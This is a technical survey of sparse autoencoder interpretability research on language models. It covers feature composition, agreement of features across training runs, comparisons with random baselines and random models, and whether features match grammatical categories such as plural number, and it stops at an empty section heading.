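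The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out the feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. When the researchers replaced them with their nearest counterparts from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. So, to some extent, the features of a large dictionary are sums of the features of a small one.

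Even so, a readable breakdown does not prove that a feature is composite. The wrong answers in the matching test described random features, so knowing that the topic was German science would have been enough to pick Einstein. A test with Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg among the options would have been harder. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained. For a typical direction of length 1, the unexplained part has length 0.67 (the square root of 0.45), and it could be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. If a model had a real unit for Einstein, that unit might well lie near the units for science and Germany, since all three make some of the same words more likely.

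The parts about spelling suggest another explanation. In feature absorption, the direction for "snake" takes on some of the direction for "starts with S". If the same thing happened here, the model would have a unit for Einstein, but the SAE would have mixed a more general spelling feature into its direction for that unit. The meta-SAE would then find a capital E in "Einstein" and an R in "rugby". Deciding between these explanations would require evidence about whether later layers use the parts separately.

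Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make features less divisible during training. A small meta-SAE learns alongside the main SAE and keeps trying to rebuild its feature directions. The main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild, proportional to

exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the meta-SAE's error on that direction and σ determines how fast the penalty fades as the error grows. Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large with 20,480 features. At the best setting, the average strength of the correlation between two features' activity fell by 7.5%, while the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. This gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. When Levinson paired each new feature with its closest counterpart in an ordinary SAE, the new one scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. Results for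 Gemma 2 9B pointed the same way but were less certain, because those SAEs had not finished training.

Levinson's examples also show that "indivisible" can mean two things. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the new SAE had separate features for its uses in "too hot" and "me too". These features are more specific than the one they replaced, whereas the parts that Leask and colleagues found in the "Einstein" feature are more general than that feature. The new features were also no easier to describe, scoring 0.68 and 0.17 compared with 0.73 for the original. Levinson accepts that the "Einstein" feature may still be "a good use of a dictionary element".

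### Two runs on the same data

Changing only the random seed is a simpler test, because both dictionaries are the same size and there is no obvious reason for one to be more detailed than the other. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one component of a layer in Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

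The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match features between the two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

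A cosine similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But matched directions can still differ, because at this threshold only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. In the Pythia SAEs, most similarities were either high or low, so the number of matches depends less on the exact threshold.

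*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of matching: the average of each feature's best similarity, the share of features whose best similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that also meet a rule like Paulo and Belrose's. The same features can score high on the first measure and much lower on the last.

Two features with similar directions could still be active on different tokens. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for features that recurred in all three of their SAEs for the even smaller Pythia 70M. The median correlation between the activity of matched features was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matching rule had usually found the right counterpart.

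Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects either, at least in vision models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model's activations, then removed another SAE's matching feature instead, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second change closely reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. The share was zero when Li shuffled the matches. The low end is partly due to the method, because Li matched every feature even if the other SAE had nothing similar.

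Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose could not match were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The algorithm had paired it with a feature that responded to characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

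Realists could reply that a language model has far more true features than an SAE has room for, so each run finds a different sample. Larger dictionaries should then overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. This does not quite refute the reply, because larger dictionaries include rarer features, which have fewer examples in the same amount of text. Longer training did increase the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the loss having many local optima where training can stop. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of what the model uses.

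### Features that return in almost every run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature returns, because an overall percentage does not show which features to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Two reference features could match the same feature in another SAE, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same result.

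The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, probably in part because the rule ignores the encoder and the dictionaries were half the size. The reappearance rates clustered near the extremes. About 52% of features, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, returned in at least 95% of runs, and about 10%, which they call unstable, returned in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between.

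Stable and unstable features respond to different kinds of text. Automated descriptions of stable features included "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, and phrases that refer to something already mentioned. Unstable features often responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

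The stable features also contributed much more to reconstruction. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable ones still reduced the explained variance much more, and replacing GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstructions made its next-token predictions much worse. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active.

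Unstable features may also be less arbitrary than they seem. As a group, they spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions of one run's unstable features accounted well for those of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different directions within the same region of activation space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

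This account fits the view that some units have several dimensions, since a plane has no preferred pair of axes. But the evidence is weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial example. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on a region of 450 dimensions or more is much less specific than agreement on a plane. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

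When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a control copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared over a wide range of matching thresholds. Most stable features therefore depend on what GPT-2 learned in training and are not just artefacts of the SAE's objective and the text. The control does not rule out errors such as absorption, which could distort real structure in the same way in every run.

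The share of stable features also depends on the SAE's design. The table shows some results for the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAE was the most consistent but reconstructed activations the worst. More training made the TopK SAE more consistent only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. Some of its features became less stable during that training, which suggests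 that directions that vary between runs still help with reconstruction.

Lim and colleagues found a way to estimate a feature's stability from a single training run. They used six simple statistics, such as how often the feature is active and how close its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, with features in crowded regions recurring more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave more freedom. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many features.

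Lim and colleagues also found that stability depended strongly on L0, the number of features active per token. About 64% of features were stable when L0 was 64, but only 3% when it was 256. Most features in the SAEs with an L0 of 256 were almost never active, and only 16% of the rest were stable.

All three of these language model studies used the same training text in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match, so SAEs that were also trained on different data might agree less.

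### SAEs trained on less text

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 25 million or more, reconstruction was usually very close to the reference's. Several other standard scores, including automated interpretability, were sometimes better with less data.

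The features themselves converged much more slowly. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. A feature has an agreed counterpart if the encoder and decoder pairings both match it to the same feature in the reference SAE. It is shared if the encoder and decoder similarities also both exceed 0.7.

| SAE | Training activations | Agreed counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
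| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| L1 | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| L1 | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An agreed counterpart can be a poor match. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 consisted of a feature for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features were described in nearly the same way, as features for comparative words such as those followed by "than".

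The SAEs' features differ more than their scores do, which is further evidence that good reconstruction does not identify a particular dictionary. It is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the amount of data, because two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations might also disagree. The matched features may overstate the similarity, because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

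Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as a data set grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the loss has only one best set of features, apart from their order, and that training finds it. If several sets fit equally well, more data can remove the noise of a small sample but cannot make one of those sets the right one.

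The source of the training text may also matter. Seonglae Cho and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs shared more features across seeds when they were trained on text generated by the language model itself. This is possibly because outside text includes material unlike anything the model learned from.

### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If features change with every run, researchers have to describe them again each time, and other groups cannot replicate explanations that depend on them. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features, because outsiders can't check them against the text. Canonical units also require consistency, because they have to be unique.

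One proposed measure pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M scored about 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features found in both dictionaries, because partial matches raise the average but don't count as shared features. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

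Rare features were much less consistent between runs. Those active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. A feature for an unusual but dangerous behaviour would probably be rare, so the features that a safety inspector most wants may also be the least consistent.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency. So the ranking depends on the settings and on how researchers measure consistency.

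Some researchers object that an SAE can be useful without being consistent, and that demanding stability too early could hold back exploration. Song and colleagues agree that a single run is fine for exploring, but they want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability. That is reasonable, but consistency would be a poor target for training because it is easy to get without finding true features. Researchers could start every SAE from the same weights, or replace the SAE with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and gives the same result every time.

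### Features in different language models

If separately trained language models had the same features, those features could not be a product of the SAE's seed or the language model's. Feature directions cannot be compared directly across models, because each model has its own axes and often a different number of dimensions. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features that were active on the same tokens. They then checked whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models, just as two maps of a city can agree even if one is rotated.

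Two measures compare how paired features are arranged in different models. The first finds the directions in the two feature spaces along which the positions of paired features are most strongly correlated. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The second measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. It gave only 0.195, although random pairs scored almost zero. Features for related concepts also had similar arrangements. For 24 pairs of emotion features in two Pythia models, the first measure gave 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

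These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and features that shared a partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The results are good evidence that features with clear counterparts have similar relations to one another, but they don't show that most features have counterparts.

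Similar arrangements of features do not show that the features are the models' own units, and Lan and colleagues state that they do not measure how well SAEs capture true features.

More recently, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary from the start for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and its own set of directions, but a given feature number was meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. But the activity of its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as that of features from separate SAEs matched afterwards.

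This agreement is partly a result of how the features were trained. In half of the training steps, the active features were selected jointly across the models, and the loss rewarded reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature values. The small drop in explained variance is more informative, because it shows that one list of features can describe four models nearly as well as four separate lists. It does not show that any of the models uses that list.

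*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of different models into a common format and trains a single SAE on the result. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. The SAE had therefore learned something that carried over to a new model, although the translation may already have made the models' activations more alike.

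## Whether trained features score better than random ones

Researchers usually judge an SAE by benchmark scores, such as how well descriptions of its features predict their activity. A null test runs the same benchmark on something random to check how informative the score is. For example, if real features pass a test 90% of the time and random ones pass it 87% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a feature is real from 50% to only 51%. A tie leaves open whether the trained features are real, because the benchmark does not distinguish them from random ones. Researchers call such controls "dead-salmon" tests, after a brain-imaging study in which common statistical methods found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

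### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who ran the recovery test with 3,200 known features, also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active and how strongly.
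- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again learns freely.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. Training adjusts the feature's threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The paper's main comparisons come from one layer of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and predicted from each description which of 100 passages activated the feature. For probing, a classifier used the single most informative feature to detect a property such as a text's topic. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either test. For causal editing, the researchers copied selected feature values from one name to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan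 but still answer that its people speak French.

| Score | Trained SAE | Random baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | soft-frozen decoder |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores are not enough to show that features are meaningful. But the four results do not all come from the same baseline, and three come from the one whose directions could still change during training.

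### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A feature that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature's direction. Let w be the random start and t a true direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8w + 0.6t also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so its cosine similarity is 0.8 with w and 0.6 with t. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions, the number in these SAEs, should reach only about 0.09 with a given target. A similarity of 0.6 would count as a match under the threshold of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for the same model.

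Several features can also combine. If four equally active features each have a similarity of 0.6 with t, their sum has a component of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 along t. Their random parts point in mostly unrelated directions, so they add up to only about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sum then has a similarity of 0.83 with t. These SAEs had about 160 active features per token that could combine.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen directions cannot match real features, because the probability that a given direction lies within the allowed distance of any random start is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but the baseline can carry a lot of information about a feature without matching it exactly.

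The researchers chose this baseline because of how SAEs train. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training and 86% by the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers suspect that SAEs succeed largely by slightly adjusting random directions, though they do not claim to have confirmed this.

Their results with tighter limits give this idea some support. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its start, so it could turn by at most 18 degrees and reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with any direction at right angles to that start. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but causal editing still scored 0.68. Directions fixed at the same kind of random start scored 0.43 on explained variance and 0.56 on causal editing. The small turn therefore accounted for most of the difference between random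 and trained directions in causal editing. The causal editing score may be too lenient, or the turn may contain much of what the SAE learned.

### What the fully frozen baselines score

The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are stricter controls. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs.

| Layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
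|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, 19 | trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| | frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, 16 | trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
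| | frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

The frozen decoder in this table contains some information about real activations, because the researchers drew its directions at random but made them favour the directions in which those activations vary most. In layer 12 of Gemma, this raised its explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

The baseline for the causal editing scores is 0.5. Each score is the average of two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. In layer 12, the trained SAE was 0.22 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05. In the other two layers, even the trained SAEs were barely above 0.5. The near-tie in those layers is weak evidence about random features, because the edits hardly worked with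 trained ones.

The trained SAEs also did better than the small gaps in the table suggest. Across all layers, designs and baselines, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison had only three runs on each side, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides perform equally.

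The benchmark adds noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeatedly scored the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, two SAEs scored once each had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, so the apparent tie may be partly due to the benchmark's inability to reliably detect small differences.

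### Scores that ignore the directions

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, not on the direction it adds. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the directions of a public SAE with about 16,000 features, so that each feature was active at the same times as before but added another feature's direction. Chanin also used a version with random weights throughout and a single threshold, set so that about as many features were active as in the original.

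| SAE | Probing, five features | Probing, larger set of tasks | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random throughout | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling did not change the probing or interpretability scores. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for them, because they measure the encoder, which is still trained. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it scored worse. In layer 12 of Gemma, its best single feature classified texts with 64% accuracy instead of 72%, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

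That is still better than one might expect from features that respond to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Another probable reason is that a trained language model gives similar activations to similar text, so the passages that score highest along a random direction may have something in common even if the model has no unit for it.

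The SAE with random weights throughout scored lower on every benchmark Chanin tried, so training does affect these scores. But without a random SAE's score for comparison, an accuracy of 74% could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE. The fall in causal editing scores is harder to interpret. Both altered SAEs scored well below 0.5, probably because neither could reconstruct activations, so passing an activation through them damaged the model's answers. The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are fairer tests of editing because they learned to reconstruct activations as well as their random parts allowed.

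### SAEs trained on random language models

A second kind of null test leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

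- the model as it was before training began
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) left in place

As a further control, they fed the trained model new random vectors in place of its token embeddings, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

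Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The result for the smallest models fits an earlier one from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

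Reconstruction scores showed a similar pattern, with the random models' explained variance generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Heap and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations, but this score is uninformative for a random model, which predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

The control suggests that a random model's features can score well because the model still gives each token a consistent vector, and an SAE can learn a feature for that token. The description "the word 'cat'" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly. In the control, a token's vector changes each time it appears, so there is no consistent vector for a feature to match.

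In a simplified case, the mathematics is short. Suppose the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse values z are the same, so an SAE trained on Wx could find the same features as one trained on x. Real models also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were at least as easy to describe sparsely as the inputs, even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may add apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

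In chess, by contrast, Adam Karvonen and colleagues had earlier used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a given word is rare and has its own meaning, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. If the structure in a random model's activations comes from the text, it should be weaker when the input is less like text.

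According to one reader's reply to the LessWrong forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the procedure for describing and scoring features partly explained them.

The two kinds of null test have different consequences, because a frozen SAE direction is arbitrary but a feature for "cat" in a random model is not. The random model represents "cat" differently from other words, and Heap and colleagues allow that the SAE may be describing this simple behaviour correctly. But a high score for such a feature doesn't show that the model learned anything, because the feature follows a division in the language that would be in the activations of almost any model.

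### What a good description can miss

Automated interpretability scores can also be high when a description is too broad, a weakness that randomisation does not reveal. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, half of the passages activated the feature and the other half were random passages that did not. Suppose a feature is active only on cats, its description is "animals", and 2% of random passages without cats mention another animal. Of 100 passages, the description correctly identifies all 50 that activate the feature and gets about one of the other 50 wrong, for a score of about 99%. The score would be much lower if the 50 inactive passages were all about dogs and horses.

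The test can miss gaps in a feature's activity in the same way. If a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short", the test detects this only when "short" appears in one of the inactive passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend "hard negatives", passages that nearly fit the description but should not activate the feature. They also cite McCann's test of whether one feature's description fits unrelated features equally well.

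### Measures that do separate trained from random

When SAEs are trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recur across seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features could still have high interpretability scores. Comparing features across seeds can therefore reveal a failure even when those scores are high.

Heap and colleagues found a difference in how many distinct tokens activate a feature. They measured it by entropy,

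H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the average rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone is no sign of quality, however, because the control with changing word vectors also had high entropy and its features were close to impossible to describe.

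Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone introducing a new SAE design should also train the three frozen baselines and report the gap on each score. This would show how much of a score depends on training, but a large gap would not show that the features are true ones. On artificial data with known features, Chanin found that a classifier using 16 SAE features could detect a single true feature with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another benchmark, which tests whether removing a few features can correct a biased classifier, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

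## Whether the features match the categories of grammar and meaning

Grammar offers a stricter test than automated interpretability scores, because linguists defined categories such as the plural and the past tense long before SAEs existed. If SAE features follow divisions in language, some of them should match these categories. However, the test depends on how sound the categories are, and linguists disagree about whether categories with the same name in different languages are really the same.

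### Whether linguists agree on the categories

In English, the verb agrees with the subject, the subject usually comes first, and "himself" normally refers back to it. These tests for the subject nearly always pick out the same phrase. The linguist Paul Schachter argued in 1976 that similar tests pick out different phrases in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. The Tagalog equivalent of "himself" refers back to whoever performs the action. But a relative clause can describe only a phrase with a particular marker, which is often a different phrase, so whether Tagalog has subjects depends on which test one trusts.

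Martin Haspelmath concluded from such cases, in *Comparative Concepts and Descriptive Categories in Crosslinguistic Studies* (2010), that each language has its own descriptive categories, which linguists establish by tests within that language. The Russian dative and the Korean dative are therefore different categories. To compare languages, he argued, linguists use comparative concepts, which they define themselves. For instance, they can define a future tense as a marker that goes with the verb and has future time as a prominent meaning. Such a definition can be more or less useful, but it doesn't describe what speakers have in their heads. Frederick Newmeyer replied that linguists need categories of form that hold across languages, and that meanings are no easier to compare than forms.

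The dispute matters little for a test within one language, because both sides accept facts such as that English plural nouns go with "these" and with plural verbs. It matters more across languages. If Haspelmath is right, a model has no particular reason to use one unit for tense in both English and Turkish, and an SAE with a separate tense feature for each language may be correct. A single tense feature for both languages would then be a substantial finding about the model, though not about human speakers.

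Even English grammar can be a misleading standard for judging features. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) sorts English verbs into 12 combinations of tense and aspect (aspect is the difference between "sings" and "is singing"), and notes that such an orderly system is exceptional. Many grammarians also deny that English has a future tense, because "will" behaves like "may" and "must". Whether an SAE with no feature for the future has missed a tense therefore depends on which textbook is used.

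### A test for a plural feature

According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the basic requirement is that a grammatical feature should keep tracking its contrast when the words change, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. This suggests five checks for a feature that supposedly marks plural nouns.

| Check | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Change the word | "dogs", "lamps", "ideas" | a feature for one kind of thing |
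| Change the spelling | "men", "children" | a feature for a final "s" |
| Try singular lookalikes | "lens", "news", "Davies" | a feature for a final "s" |
| Keep the word and change the number | "one deer", "two deer" | a feature for certain tokens |
| Edit the feature | "The men in the park" followed by "is" or "are" | a detector that the model does not use |

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) ran nearly the whole test in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on the token embeddings of Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for features that affect whether the model continues with a singular or plural verb.

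One of Pythia's plural features responded strongly to "men", "women" and "children", so it was not just detecting a final "s". But it was most active on words for people and organisations. A second plural feature responded most to words for objects, such as lamps and buckets, and a third to words from art, learning and religion. The words that most activated the third feature also included "Music" and the surnames "Davies" and "Richards", so it failed the check with lookalikes. None of these features could pass the check with "deer", which needs features from later layers because a token has the same embedding in every context.

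For the last check, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. They gave the feature on the plural noun the value it has on the singular one, then measured the model's preference for singular verbs, B, which combines the log-probability ratios of 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are". The strength of the edit is the fraction of the gap that it closes:

strength = (B_edited − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

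Suppose B is 1.2 after "The man in the park" and −1.3 after "The men in the park". An edit of strength 0.56 would raise the second value to 0.1, making the model almost equally likely to produce a singular or a plural verb. The table gives the results for the strongest plural feature in each model, on sentences such as "The man that the dog sees".

| Model | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
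|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

These are large effects for single features, but a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature that way. Another feature, in Pythia's fifth layer, strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of such sentences. In unedited sentences, however, its activity followed the number of the nearer noun ("dog") rather than that of the distant subject ("man"), which the next verb must agree with. The model therefore doesn't use it for long-distance agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a feature must also take clearly different values in singular and plural contexts without any editing.

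Their SAEs did not help with the query vectors, which partly determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. One attention head carries grammatical number from the subject to the end of the sentence. Removing a single SAE feature from its query vector weakened this link by more than half for 11.04% of features, while removing a random direction did so in 11.62% of cases.

Nearly all the number features marked plurals. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the models treat singular as the default, much as many linguists call singular the "unmarked" number. But an SAE could produce this pattern from a model that treats singular and plural alike. Suppose the model represents "dog" as w + d and "dogs" as w − d, where w is a direction for the word and d is one for number. With separate features for w, d and −d, each form needs two active features. If the word's feature is instead w + d, "dog" needs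 only that feature, and "dogs" needs that feature plus twice −d. Both sets of features reconstruct the two forms exactly, but the second is sparser and has no feature for singular.

The edits are better evidence of a default. If the model handled singular and plural alike, edits in both directions should work about equally well. In Pythia and Gemma, making plurals singular worked much better than the reverse, which supports the researchers' reading. In Llama, edits to the main feature worked better for making singulars plural.

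### Many grammatical and semantic contrasts

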